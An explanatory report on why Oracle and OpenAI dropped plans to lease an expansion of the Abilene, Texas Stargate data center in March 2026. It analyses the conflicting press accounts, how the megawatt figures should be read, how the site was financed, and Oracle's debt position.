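# The collapse of Oracle and OpenAI's talks to expand the Abilene Stargate campus (March 2026)

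## The Abilene campus and the planned expansion

In March 2026 Oracle, a software and cloud computing company, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dropped a tentative plan to lease a large expansion next to their flagship AI data center in Abilene, Texas. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) first reported the decision on 6 March, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. OpenAI then confirmed that it had considered expanding the campus and had chosen other locations. Microsoft took the expansion site later that month.

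An AI data center is a building full of specialised chips, plus the transformers, cables and cooling equipment that keep them running. Companies usually give its size in electrical power, because the electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW). Insurance Journal (2026), which carried Bloomberg's article in full, compared a gigawatt to the capacity of one nuclear reactor, enough to power roughly 750,000 houses.

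The failed talks were about leasing two buildings planned for land next to the existing Abilene campus. The campus has eight buildings, totaling about 1.2 GW, which the developer Crusoe began constructing in June 2024 and which Oracle leases to serve OpenAI. The collapse of the talks changed nothing for these eight buildings. Press coverage often confused the two sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, news outlets and social media accounts had within hours reduced the whole affair to the word "canceled".

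### Who does what, and who pays whom

Lancium, an energy company from The Woodlands, Texas, owns the land under the campus. Baxtel's *Lancium*, an entry in a directory of data centers, also lists it as the owner of the campus's electrical infrastructure, which connects to the Texas grid through the utility AEP Texas. The City of Abilene annexed more than 800 acres for Lancium's project in 2021. The developers first planned a cryptocurrency mine and redesigned the project when demand for AI took off, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*. Lancium offers data center companies land that already has a route to power. Data Center Frontier's *Crusoe Adds 4.5 GW Natural Gas to Fuel AI* lists land acquisition, the grid connection and site engineering among Lancium's services.

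Crusoe is the developer, the company that builds and owns a data center and leases it out. It started in 2018 by running cryptocurrency computers on natural gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off as waste. At Abilene it rents the land from Lancium under what its law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), called "a complex ground lease". Crusoe (2024) announced in July of that year that it would own and develop the data center. It shares ownership with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure through a $15 billion joint venture to pay for all eight buildings (Crusoe, 2025).

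Oracle is the tenant, though the developers did not name it at first. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) identifies the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscaler", meaning one of the few companies that run cloud computing on the largest scale, with a long lease on the entire campus. Press reports had pointed to Oracle since October 2024, and in May 2025 the Financial Times added details of the deal. According to Deccan Chronicle's account of that report, *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*, Oracle had agreed to lease the site for 15 years and would buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips to fill it, then lease the computing power to OpenAI. The number of chips matches Crusoe's plans, which allowed for up to 50,000 GB200s in each of the eight buildings.

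OpenAI trains its models and runs ChatGPT on the machines at Abilene, but owns neither the machines nor the buildings. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Epoch AI tracks large data centers through satellite images and regulatory filings.

Payments run in the opposite direction, starting with OpenAI, which pays Oracle for computing power. Oracle uses its own funds and borrowing to pay Nvidia for the chips, and it pays rent to the venture that Crusoe leads. Crusoe pays Lancium for the use of the land. A tenant in Oracle's position commits to a long lease and a very large chip order based on one customer's promise to pay, so it has good reason to want that promise before it signs anything with the developer. That is presumably why OpenAI took part in the expansion talks with Crusoe and Oracle, even though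 only Crusoe's side and Oracle's would have been parties to a lease.

The expansion site would have followed the same pattern. Lancium bought the land in 2025, according to Baxtel, and EnergyCapital HTX's *Woodlands-based Lancium teams up on West Texas data center campus* also lists Lancium as the owner. Crusoe was to build there, as it is now doing for Microsoft, and only the tenant and the user were undecided.

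### From Stargate to a "potential" expansion

The Abilene campus predates the Stargate programme. In October 2024, three months before the companies announced it, SiliconANGLE (2024) named Oracle as the campus's reputed tenant and said the site would host OpenAI's work. Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, was reportedly also involved.

Stargate was announced at the White House on 21 January 2025. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described it as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. The initial shareholders were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. According to the same statement on OpenAI's website, *Announcing The Stargate Project*, SoftBank had financial responsibility and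 OpenAI had operational responsibility. Stargate's power target was 10 GW.

Within half a year, OpenAI was using the name Stargate for more than the company. It described Stargate as its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which covered its arrangements with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. In practice, a "Stargate site" is therefore a place where someone is building capacity for OpenAI under that name. The shareholders of January 2025 are not necessarily paying for it jointly, and at Abilene the landlord is a venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure.

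OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), published on 22 July, gave that wider description and announced the largest single piece of the programme. Under the agreement, Oracle would develop 4.5 GW of capacity for OpenAI in the United States, in addition to the Abilene campus. Two months later OpenAI put the amount at "up to" 4.5 GW and the value of the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years. The July announcement did not name any sites. As the companies presented it, the agreement was for an amount of capacity rather than particular buildings, so they could drop one location and make up the capacity at another.

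Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had been discussing since mid-2025 how to expand the Abilene facility from 1.2 GW to about 2.0 GW, according to the Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal.

The public first heard of the plan on 23 September 2025, when OpenAI and Oracle brought journalists and politicians to the half-finished campus. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters they had seen "a small fraction of what this site will eventually be" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*). The companies announced five new sites that day. Oracle was to develop three of them, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a Midwestern location that turned out to be in Wisconsin. SoftBank was the partner for the other two, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas.

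The Abilene expansion was not among the five. OpenAI (2025) mentioned it separately, as "an additional potential expansion of 600 megawatts" near the flagship site. SoftBank (2025) published the same text, and Oracle (2025) wrote of a "potential additional expansion" in a fact sheet of the same date. Goldman's article, however, dropped "potential" and described an expansion on another site "which will draw 600 megawatts".

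How much the companies were counting on those 600 MW depends on what their 5.5 GW capacity figure included, which OpenAI and Oracle described differently. OpenAI wrote that the three new Oracle sites and the expansion could together deliver over 5.5 GW, while Oracle also counted the existing Abilene campus toward that figure. Oracle's version fits better with the "nearly 7 gigawatts" that OpenAI announced for Stargate as a whole. Adding the two SoftBank sites' 1.5 GW to the 5.5 GW gives about 7 GW, but the total would have been above 8 GW if the 5.5 GW had left out the campus.

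Oracle counted roughly 3.7 GW at the three new sites and 4.3 GW with the expansion, just short of the 4.5 GW in the July agreement. On those figures, dropping the expansion would have left a gap for other sites to fill, but they are too rough to settle the matter. By April 2026 Epoch AI was putting the same three sites at 5.5 GW without Abilene, so either the plans had grown or the two sets of figures measured different things.

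Oracle and OpenAI never signed a lease for the expansion, so they had no contract to break when they ended the talks. Tom's Hardware described "a separate, never-finalized expansion lease", and Bloomberg's sources spoke of "tentative plans to lease". OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, wrote only that the company had "considered" expanding further. *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports* (Babu and Singh, 2026) linked the abandoned plan to the 600 MW announced in September and cited a source who said that another of the campuses under construction would supply that capacity instead.

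Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* dates the start of land clearing for the two buildings to November 2025, four months before the talks collapsed. Crusoe had begun the work without a signed tenant, so when Oracle and OpenAI withdrew, it had a site in preparation and nobody to rent it.

### Why the megawatt figures disagree

Readers of the coverage in March 2026 could find the expansion described as 600, 700, 800 or 900 MW. Most of the disagreement comes from two ways of measuring a data center. IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers themselves. Facility power is everything the site draws, including the cooling, the lighting and the losses in transformers and cables, so it is always the larger number. Engineers call the ratio of the two power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

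PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

*Crusoe's 2025 Impact Report* (Chan, 2026) gives a design power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 to 1.4 for the first phase at Abilene, averaged over a year, compared with an industry average of 1.54. A site with a PUE of 1.3 needs 130 MW for every 100 MW its computers use.

Capacity figures for the eight existing buildings mix the two measures. Crusoe (2024) gave the first two buildings a joint capacity of 206 MW, or 103 MW each. In September 2026 Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that six of the eight buildings, representing 618 MW and 75% of the total, had been handed over to the customer. That is also 103 MW per building, which implies 824 MW for the whole campus. Epoch AI gives 824 MW as the campus's IT power.

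Yet nearly everyone, Crusoe included, describes the campus as 1.2 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) specifies that this figure is facility power. It also equals the combined rating of the two substations Epoch AI identified on the site, 200 MW and 1 GW. Dividing 1,200 by 824 gives 1.46, slightly above Crusoe's design range. This is probably because Crusoe's range is a yearly average, whereas the power supply has to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of a Texas summer. The campus also cools its chips with a closed liquid loop, which uses less water but more electricity than evaporative cooling. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) uses about the same ratio to convert 200 MW in operation at Abilene into about 300 MW of facility power.

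Crusoe's announcements switch between the measures without saying so. Crusoe (2026), the press release of 27 March on the Microsoft project, describes the first phase as "two 100 MW buildings" and says six more bring the campus to 1.2 GW. Subtracting the first phase's 200 MW from that total would make the later six far bigger, at about 167 MW each, but by Magouyrk's figures all the buildings average 103 MW.

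There are five figures for the expansion site. The 24 March figure comes from Reuters' summary of Bloomberg's first report of the Microsoft deal.

| Size | Source | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 MW | OpenAI, September 2025 | Not stated |
| About 800 MW | Insurance Journal, March 2026, as growth from 1.2 to about 2.0 GW | Not stated, but the 1.2 GW is facility power |
| Roughly 700 MW | Reuters, 24 March 2026 | Not stated |
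| 900 MW | Crusoe, 27 March 2026 | Not stated; size of the site and also output of its power plant |
| 672 MW | Crusoe, 27 March 2026, as two buildings of 336 MW | IT power |

Only the last figure is clearly defined, since Crusoe specifies 336 MW of "critical IT load" for each building. The 700 MW that Reuters relayed is probably the same quantity, rounded up. Crusoe's 900 MW is 1.34 times 672 MW, a ratio within the design range for the first phase, and Crusoe adds it to the existing campus's 1.2 GW to reach a total of 2.1 GW. Both facts suggest that the 900 MW is facility power. However, 900 MW is also the capacity of the gas plant that Crusoe plans to build there, which need not match the buildings' demand, so Crusoe may be describing the site by its generating capacity.

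The 800 MW and 600 MW figures date from when Oracle and OpenAI were still negotiating. The 800 MW is the difference between two totals, and since the lower total is facility power, the difference should be too. The 600 MW is harder to classify. Goldman took it to be what the site would draw, which would make it facility power and leave only 430 to 500 MW for the computers at Crusoe's design ratio. But the companies were discussing growth of about 800 MW when they announced 600 MW, and 800 divided by 600 is 1.33, almost exactly the ratio between the two figures Crusoe later gave for Microsoft. The simplest explanation is that 600 MW was the IT power and 800 MW the facility power of the same plan, which had grown by about a tenth when Microsoft took it over. No company has confirmed this. Both numbers are round, so the matching ratio may be a coincidence, and the September announcement may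 have described a smaller project.

The number of buildings is also a poor guide to size. Adding two buildings to the existing eight increases the count by a quarter, but each new building takes more than three times the IT power of an old one, so the new pair takes 672 MW, compared with 824 MW for the existing eight. O'Brien wrote that the ten together would supply 2.1 GW "of computing capacity", but the computers would receive about 1.5 GW, with most of the remainder going to cooling. The expansion Oracle and OpenAI had been discussing would have increased the campus's facility power by about two thirds.

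## What was reported, confirmed and denied

### Delays reported before March 2026

Three months before the news from Abilene, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had pushed back completion of some of its other data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, largely because of shortages of labor and materials (*Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). The report cited unnamed people familiar with the work. It appeared on 12 December, days after Oracle announced quarterly cloud revenue below Wall Street's expectations. According to Fortune (2025), investors were already worried about how Oracle would pay for so much construction, and the shares fell that day.

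Oracle denied the report. Its spokesperson Michael Egbert told Reuters that there had been "no delays to any sites required to meet our contractual commitments", according to Asianet Newsable. He added that Oracle and OpenAI had agreed on the sites and delivery dates after signing the contract. The report and the denial can both be true, because Egbert's statement covers only contractual commitments. If the contract allows delivery in 2028, a building that Oracle had hoped to finish in 2027 can slip by a year without Oracle breaking any commitment.

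The delayed sites were almost certainly not at Abilene. The eight buildings there were due in 2026, and Oracle had no lease on the expansion site, so it had no contractual completion date to push back. One of Oracle's two chief executives had also said that Abilene was on track, according to Benzinga's *Oracle Pushes Back On OpenAI Data Center Delay Claims* (2025). Egbert expressed confidence in Oracle's "future expansion plans" but did not say which sites these covered.

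In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported on a different problem, the state of the Stargate company itself. According to Chen's summary in *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*, the joint venture had no dedicated team and no facilities under development more than a year after the White House announcement, because the partners disagreed over leadership, structure and financial responsibility. Anissa Gardizy, who covers data centers for The Information, wrote on 23 February that people in the industry, including some at OpenAI, had long joked that Stargate was less a master plan than a "vibe". Construction at Abilene continued because that campus belongs to Crusoe's venture.

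Nobody appears to have reported before 6 March that the Abilene expansion itself was delayed. But readers had already seen headlines about late Oracle data centers and a stalled Stargate, so they could easily take the news from Abilene as another report of delays.

### Bloomberg's report and OpenAI's confirmation

Bloomberg's story of Friday 6 March, by Ed Ludlow, Brody Ford and Dina Bass, relied on people who asked not to be identified because the talks were private. According to the text in Insurance Journal, these people said that the negotiations had "stretched on" before falling apart, and that financing and OpenAI's "often-changing demand forecasting" had complicated them.

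The reporters gave no other details about the causes, such as which company had trouble with the financing, what terms were in dispute or whether OpenAI's forecasts had gone up or down. They did not say when the talks ended or call either problem decisive. Later summaries were firmer. Tom's Hardware, for example, wrote that the companies dropped the expansion "after financing negotiations failed", while the original reporters had said only that financing complicated the talks.

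Bloomberg's sources also described strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe after winter weather put some of the campus's buildings out of action for days. The reporters presented this as an additional difficulty and did not say it had ended the talks. Both companies replied that their relationship was strong. Crusoe said it and Oracle were "operating in lockstep" at Abilene and could deliver large projects faster than anyone else in the industry. Oracle said it was proud of the relationship and its progress in bringing capacity online. Neither company mentioned the expansion in its quoted statement.

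Bloomberg also reported that work on the existing campus was continuing and that the 4.5-gigawatt agreement remained on track. That day, Reuters's own source also said the agreement was on track, and added that two of the eight buildings were running. The source said another campus would supply the 600 MW, which indirectly confirmed that the expansion talks had collapsed. However, Reuters cited only Bloomberg for the reasons, so its article does not independently confirm that financing or forecasts were to blame.

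OpenAI declined to comment before publication. Katti later wrote that OpenAI "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* identifies the statement as a post on X. Katti's statement is the best evidence for the central claim in Bloomberg's report because it comes from a named executive of one of the companies in the talks.

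Katti's post is much weaker evidence about the causes. Katti described the decision as OpenAI's own choice to change location without reducing the amount of computing it wanted, but gave no reason, date or new location and did not mention Oracle. An executive would have had good reason to describe the result as a choice even if the financing had fallen through. The wording is therefore as consistent with Bloomberg's account of the talks as with a simple preference for other sites.

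Some headlines went well beyond Bloomberg's reporting. Tom's Hardware announced a "massive Stargate data center canceled" in its headline, though the article said that Oracle's wider partnership with OpenAI was unchanged. By the weekend, the false claim that the data center had been canceled was circulating alongside the true one about the expansion, and Oracle's response is hard to interpret without distinguishing the two.

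### The accounts of The Information and CNBC

On Monday 9 March Gardizy published a different version of events. According to The Information, OpenAI had turned down more capacity at Abilene several weeks earlier, but Oracle had still planned to expand there for another AI customer and dropped the plan only "last weekend". Gardizy's source for Oracle's continued interest was someone involved in the talks.

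If that person was right, Oracle did not give up the site until some weeks after OpenAI declined it, and the two decisions may have had different causes. OpenAI's preference for other locations can explain why OpenAI declined, but not why Oracle then gave up a site for which it had another customer in mind. Bloomberg instead reported that Oracle and OpenAI decided together not to go ahead, and its article did not mention another Oracle customer.

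The date of Oracle's decision is also uncertain. Gardizy's newsletter, published on a Monday morning, placed it "last weekend", which could mean 7 and 8 March or 28 February and 1 March. If it was the later weekend, Oracle was still pursuing the site when Bloomberg reported that the plan was dead. The earlier weekend fits better with the rest of Bloomberg's report, whose sources said that by 6 March Nvidia had already paid Crusoe a deposit and was helping it recruit Meta as a tenant. Crusoe could have talked to Meta while Oracle was still interested, but the deposit and Nvidia's help make more sense if Oracle had already withdrawn.

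The business broadcaster CNBC published its own report the same Monday. According to *Oracle Says Flagship Data Center Expansion On Track* (Malik, 2026), CNBC's sources said OpenAI was no longer interested in funding the expansion. The additional capacity was about a year away, and by then OpenAI hoped to have Nvidia's next generation of chips in larger clusters elsewhere. "Funding" presumably means committing to pay Oracle for the computing power, since OpenAI was not going to own the buildings.

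The Information gave much the same reason. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, it reported that power at the expansion site would not be ready for roughly a year, when Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would be available, and called this the "real reason" OpenAI had walked away. The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because they appeared on the same day and both relied on unnamed people, who may have been the same people or at least on the same side of the negotiations.

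These accounts partly fit with Bloomberg's. If a customer asks for 600 MW in mid-2025 and decides by early 2026 that it wants newer chips in larger clusters, its forecast has changed, so CNBC and The Information may have been describing in detail what Bloomberg's sources called changing needs. The same change could have contributed to the financing problem, because lenders become more cautious when the final customer hesitates.

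The versions differ more sharply on who ended the plan. Bloomberg's sources said that negotiations broke down, while The Information's said that OpenAI turned the expansion down. Later coverage moved towards The Information's version. When Crusoe announced its Microsoft project on 27 March, Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft was taking over the site "after OpenAI declined to pursue it". This matches Katti's post but leaves out Oracle, whose part in the decision remains the least documented.

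### Oracle's posts on X

Oracle first responded publicly on the night of 8 to 9 March, before The Information and CNBC had published. In a post on X, it called recent coverage of the Abilene site "false and incorrect", without naming an outlet or quoting the claim it objected to. Capacity's *Oracle denies it’s abandoned Texas AI data centre expansion* (2026) reproduced the statements that followed, none of which mentions an expansion at Abilene.

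Oracle first addressed its relationship with Crusoe, writing that the two companies were "operating in lockstep" and building at a "record-breaking pace". This responded to Bloomberg's passage about strained relations, but Bloomberg's article had already included almost the same sentence in a statement from Crusoe. Outsiders cannot check a company's description of its own partnership.

Oracle then said that "two buildings are completely operational and the rest of the campus is on track." Reuters' source had also said that two buildings were running. Bloomberg had not reported that the data center was cancelled, though Oracle's statement is a fair reply to anyone who believed it was. "On track" is vague because Oracle gave no dates. Epoch AI concluded from satellite images taken later that month that the third and fourth buildings looked complete but were not fully operational, although a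 regulatory filing had given a completion date for the fourth that had already passed.

Oracle's most informative statement was that it had "completed leasing for the additional 4.5GW" under its agreement with OpenAI and could meet its commitments. This was also consistent with Bloomberg's report, which had described the agreement as on track. It even supports the report, because if the leasing was complete, Oracle must have completed it without the expansion site, where it had no lease. Oracle did not list the leases, so it is unclear whether another location had replaced the Abilene expansion or the expansion had never counted towards the 4.5 GW.

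Oracle closed by saying that it "continuously" evaluates sites around the world to meet demand for its cloud service. It did not address the talks any more directly. The remark would be true whether Oracle had just rejected the expansion site or was still considering it for another customer.

Oracle did not say in its post whether it had negotiated for the expansion site, whether the negotiations had ended, who had ended them or what part financing had played. Ludlow responded on X that the companies were "not moving ahead with the planned expansion lease", while the larger agreement remained on track. He was quoting Bloomberg's original article and withdrew none of it, although Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) called his response a correction.

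Oracle posted again early on Tuesday 10 March, after the reports about newer chips had come out and hours before it was due to publish quarterly results. This post, which Malik quotes, was more specific than the first. Oracle said that Abilene was on schedule, with 200 MW operational, and that "Any claim that the planned capacity at this site is delayed is inaccurate." The 200 MW corresponds to the IT power of two buildings, so it adds nothing to the earlier statement. Oracle was still giving the same figure on 22 April, and Epoch AI then moved its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November.

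Oracle's denial, which used the words "planned capacity" and "delayed", could have been true even if Oracle had already given up the expansion site. Its September fact sheet had called the expansion only "potential", so "planned capacity" may have meant just the eight existing buildings, in which case the denial did not address the expansion. Even if the phrase did include the expansion, Bloomberg had reported that the companies had dropped it, and a project that its tenant has abandoned is not delayed.

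In the same post, Oracle accused the media of "a fundamental misunderstanding of how AI data centers are built and operated". It said its data centers are designed for several generations of hardware from a range of suppliers, evidently in reply to the reports that OpenAI preferred newer chips elsewhere. The objection is relevant because a building that can hold newer chips need not be out of date when it opens. But CNBC's sources had also said that OpenAI wanted larger clusters in other places, and Oracle did not dispute that.

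Many readers took the posts as a denial that the expansion was off. Capacity reported in its headline that Oracle had denied abandoning the expansion, and Malik's headline described the expansion as "on track", but Oracle had written neither. Malik also wrote that the whole 4.5-gigawatt agreement was for Abilene, but it covers several sites. To anyone who makes that mistake, Oracle's statement that it had completed the leasing sounds like a promise to go ahead with the expansion. Oracle's shares rose 2% in early premarket trading on Tuesday, and Malik attributed the rise to the supposed clarification.

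Tom's Hardware suggests that Oracle's tone was sharp because shareholders had sued the company over its disclosures about the building programme and its stock had lost more than half its value since September. Oracle had an interest in reassuring investors before it reported its results. The lawsuit also gave it a reason to avoid specific statements that might prove false, which may be why it attacked the coverage in broad terms and was careful about the facts.

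### The fake LinkedIn post

By 9 March, people were also sharing a screenshot of a supposed LinkedIn post as inside confirmation. They described its author, named as "Michael Su", as someone connected with OpenAI or Crusoe. The technology writer Ed Zitron called the post "more than likely fake". Tom's Hardware, which also judged it fake, reported that Zitron cited a deepfake scanner's result, a profile address that read "michaelsermon" and the lack of any verifiable employment at the companies listed. The profile has since disappeared. The mismatched name and missing work history are reason enough to disregard the post, even without the scanner result. Bloomberg's central claim does not depend on the post, because Katti had already confirmed under a real name that OpenAI would not expand at Abilene.

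### Where each claim stands

| Claim | Status | Who said so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI considered expanding at Abilene and chose other locations | Confirmed | Katti, for OpenAI |
| Oracle did not take the expansion site | Confirmed in effect on 27 March | Crusoe, by announcing Microsoft's project there |
| The 4.5-gigawatt agreement continues | Confirmed | Oracle |
| Financing and changing forecasts complicated the talks | Unnamed sources | Bloomberg |
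| OpenAI declined weeks earlier, and Oracle pursued the site for another customer | Unnamed sources | The Information |
| OpenAI wanted newer chips in larger clusters elsewhere | Unnamed sources; Oracle replied that its buildings can take newer chips | CNBC |
| Relations between Oracle and Crusoe were strained | Disputed by both companies | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Some other Oracle sites for OpenAI slipped from 2027 to 2028 | Disputed by Oracle | Bloomberg Law's unnamed sources |

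## How the expansion would have been financed

Bloomberg's sources said that financing had complicated the talks, but no public document shows which financing term was in dispute at Abilene. "Financing" could mean several things, because a data center of this kind needs one large sum for the building and a larger one for the chips, and different companies raise them. Both sums depend on the final customer's promise to pay. The existing campus is the best guide to how the expansion would have been financed, because the two projects involved the same developer, tenant and customer.

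### Borrowing against a lease

A developer like Crusoe needs outside money because it does not have billions of dollars of its own to spend on buildings. It first finds a large company to sign a long lease on a planned building, so that banks and investors can see where their repayment will come from. Investors then pay part of the cost in return for equity, a share of the ownership, and a bank provides most of the rest as a construction loan. Once the building is finished and the tenant is paying rent, the owners can usually replace that loan with cheaper long-term debt.

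The first two buildings at Abilene followed this order. In October 2024, when Crusoe announced a $3.4 billion joint venture to pay for them, the tenant had already leased the whole project but would not move in until 2025 (Crusoe, 2024). Crusoe called the arrangement a "fully funded forward takeout". In a forward takeout, an investor commits to taking over a building before the developer has finished it. Bill Stein of Primary Digital Infrastructure said such purchases let developers "recycle capital", meaning they get their money back and can start the next project.

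JPMorgan arranged a construction loan for $2.3 billion (68%) of the $3.4 billion, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025).

The other six buildings were financed in the same way, on a larger scale. Crusoe started construction in March 2025 and announced their funding in May, when the venture grew to $15 billion for all eight buildings. JPMorgan again arranged the loans. Gardizy's *JPMorgan to Lend More Than $7 Billion For OpenAI Data Center* reported that the bank's second loan left the campus fully funded. DBTA's *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas*, which summarizes the Financial Times, puts the two loans at $9.6 billion together and the owners' own cash at around $5 billion. The total, about $14.6 billion, is close to the announced size of the venture, and the bank's share is again about two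 thirds.

The eight buildings account for $11.2 billion of that, based on Gardizy's figure of $1.4 billion each, which the technology writer Siegler quotes. The other $3.8 billion or so presumably covers items such as interest during construction and the 300 MW of on-site power generation that Kirkland & Ellis list as part of the project.

JPMorgan's loans depend more on Oracle than on Crusoe, because the rent has to cover the interest and repayments. If the rent stopped, the bank would be left with a claim on specialised buildings in West Texas. A 15-year lease signed by a company of Oracle's size makes the loan resemble a loan to Oracle itself. If the tenant's finances weaken, a lender can charge a higher rate or lend a smaller share of the cost, leaving the owners to find more cash. It can also ask the tenant to guarantee the developer's debt. Oracle has given at least one such guarantee,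 for up to $3.3 billion of a landlord's borrowing, due in September 2026. Its annual report for the year to 31 May 2026 disclosed the guarantee but did not name the site (Oracle, 2026).

### What the tenant pays for

The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on Nvidia chips for Abilene, or roughly $100,000 each. That is more than two and a half times the cost of Crusoe's whole building venture. A bank that lends to Crusoe does not bear this expense directly, but it has to consider whether Oracle will still be able to pay its rent.

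Oracle's customer contracts and leases differ in length. If the expansion had combined a 15-year lease, like the one on the existing campus, with a five-year commitment from OpenAI, like the one in their wider partnership, Oracle would have owed rent for ten years after OpenAI's commitment ended.

Oracle describes this risk in its annual report in general terms, without naming OpenAI. It says its leases "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts" and that, if a customer does not renew, Oracle may be unable to find another use for the space on acceptable terms. It adds that some customers may be heavily in debt. The long lease protects the landlord's bank but is risky for Oracle, because Oracle has to pay whether or not OpenAI does.

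### Where the deal could have stopped

OpenAI could have ended the plan by declining to commit to the capacity. Oracle would then have had no income to cover the rent and the chips unless it found another customer. The Information reported that OpenAI declined and that Oracle kept considering the site for another customer.

Until a lease was signed, Oracle, Crusoe, and Crusoe's investors and lenders could each have walked away. Even with OpenAI's commitment, Oracle could also have refused the lease if it thought it already depended too much on one customer or disliked the rent. The rent depends on what Crusoe's investors and lenders charge, and they could have turned the project down or set terms that pushed the rent above what Oracle would accept. Crusoe could have waited for a tenant whose signature would get it a cheaper loan.

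Banks also limit how much they lend against a single company, however sound it is, which can make them hesitate to finance more projects for the same tenant. Oracle lists "lender concentration limits" among the things that could raise its borrowing costs or restrict its access to debt. JPMorgan had already arranged $9.6 billion of loans that rely on Oracle's rent at Abilene, and a loan for the expansion would have added to that total unless other lenders took most of it. No report says these limits affected the expansion, but they can make financing difficult even when every company involved is solvent.

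In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, part-owner of the Abilene campus, would not fund a $10 billion data center in Michigan that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that lenders had pushed for stricter lease and debt terms as they grew more worried about Oracle's spending. Oracle responded that the site's developer, Related Digital, had chosen a different investor from several candidates and that the deal was on schedule. The Michigan project went ahead, so financing for Oracle leases was still available, but Blue Owl's refusal suggests that the investors who knew Oracle's projects best had become more selective by the time of the Abilene talks.

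### Oracle's finances in early 2026

Oracle entered 2026 with more debt than a year earlier and far larger remaining performance obligations, the value of signed contracts that a company has not yet booked as revenue.

| Date | Borrowings | Remaining performance obligations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 May 2025 | $92.6 billion | $138 billion |
| 31 August 2025 | $91.3 billion | $455 billion |
| 30 November 2025 | $108.1 billion | $523 billion |
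| 28 February 2026 | $124.7 billion, long-term only | $553 billion |
| 31 May 2026 | $129.5 billion | $638 billion |

The figures come from Oracle's filings and results, except the borrowings for February 2026, which come from OpenCapital's *Long Term Notes And Loans*, a page that compiles companies' filings. The February figure excludes debt due within a year, so Oracle's total debt at that date was higher.

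Oracle's signed contracts grew by $317 billion in the three months to August 2025, close to the value of its partnership with OpenAI. If Oracle booked all of that partnership as a signed contract, OpenAI made up more than half of the $553 billion in contracts that Oracle reported in March 2026. Oracle had also begun to add other large customers, and in December 2025 it credited Meta and Nvidia, among others, with the latest increase.

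A contract of this kind brings in money slowly. In its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter ending 31 August, Oracle expected to recognize only 10% of the $455 billion as revenue within a year and another 25% in the two years after that. But it has to equip the data centers before it can charge anyone for using them, so each new contract on these terms increases the cash it needs in the meantime.

Free cash flow measures the gap between the cash a company's business brings in and its capital expenditures, which are its spending on long-lived assets such as servers. Oracle's shortfall was about $0.4 billion in the year to May 2025. *Oracle blows investors away with 22% 'hyper growth'* (Gerut, 2026) reports a shortfall of $24.7 billion over the 12 months to February 2026. The main cause was capital expenditure, which Oracle expected to rise from $21.2 billion to $50 billion in a single year,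 and which reached $55.7 billion by the end of that year.

Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global Visible Alpha, told Gerut that Oracle's debt was three to four times its equity (its assets minus everything it owes). Otto called that "pretty significant leverage" and described Oracle as the one exception to the large cloud companies' good finances. The ratio had fallen from about 4.4 on the May 2025 figures because Oracle's equity grew faster than its debt. Its debt still left Oracle with less room for mistakes than its larger competitors had.

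On top of its debt, Oracle had signed leases worth $260 billion by 31 May 2026, nearly all for data centers, that had not yet begun and so did not appear on its balance sheet. This commitment was twice what Oracle owed lenders at the time, though it can pay the rent over the leases' terms of 15 to 19 years and out of income from the same buildings.

### What lenders charged

Investors were still willing to lend Oracle large amounts. In February 2026 the company announced a plan to raise up to $50 billion in debt and equity, and within days it had raised $30 billion. About $25 billion came from bonds and the rest from mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and later turns into ordinary shares. Oracle (2026) said in its 10 March results that investors had placed a record volume of orders, well above what it was selling.

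The bonds cost Oracle more than similar ones had five months earlier, as a comparison of the two sales in its annual report shows.

| Term | Rate, September 2025 | Rate, February 2026 | Increase, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 4.45% | 4.95% | 0.50 |
| 10 years | 5.20% | 5.70% | 0.50 |
| 20 years | 5.875% | 6.55% | 0.675 |
| 30 years | 5.95% | 6.70% | 0.75 |
| 40 years | 6.10% | 6.85% | 0.75 |

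Part of the increase may reflect a general rise in interest rates between the two sales, in which case the table overstates how far confidence in Oracle had fallen. The increase was largest for the longest loans. This may be because lenders trusted Oracle to pay in the next few years but were less sure about the decades after that, although long-term rates can also rise faster than short-term ones for other reasons.

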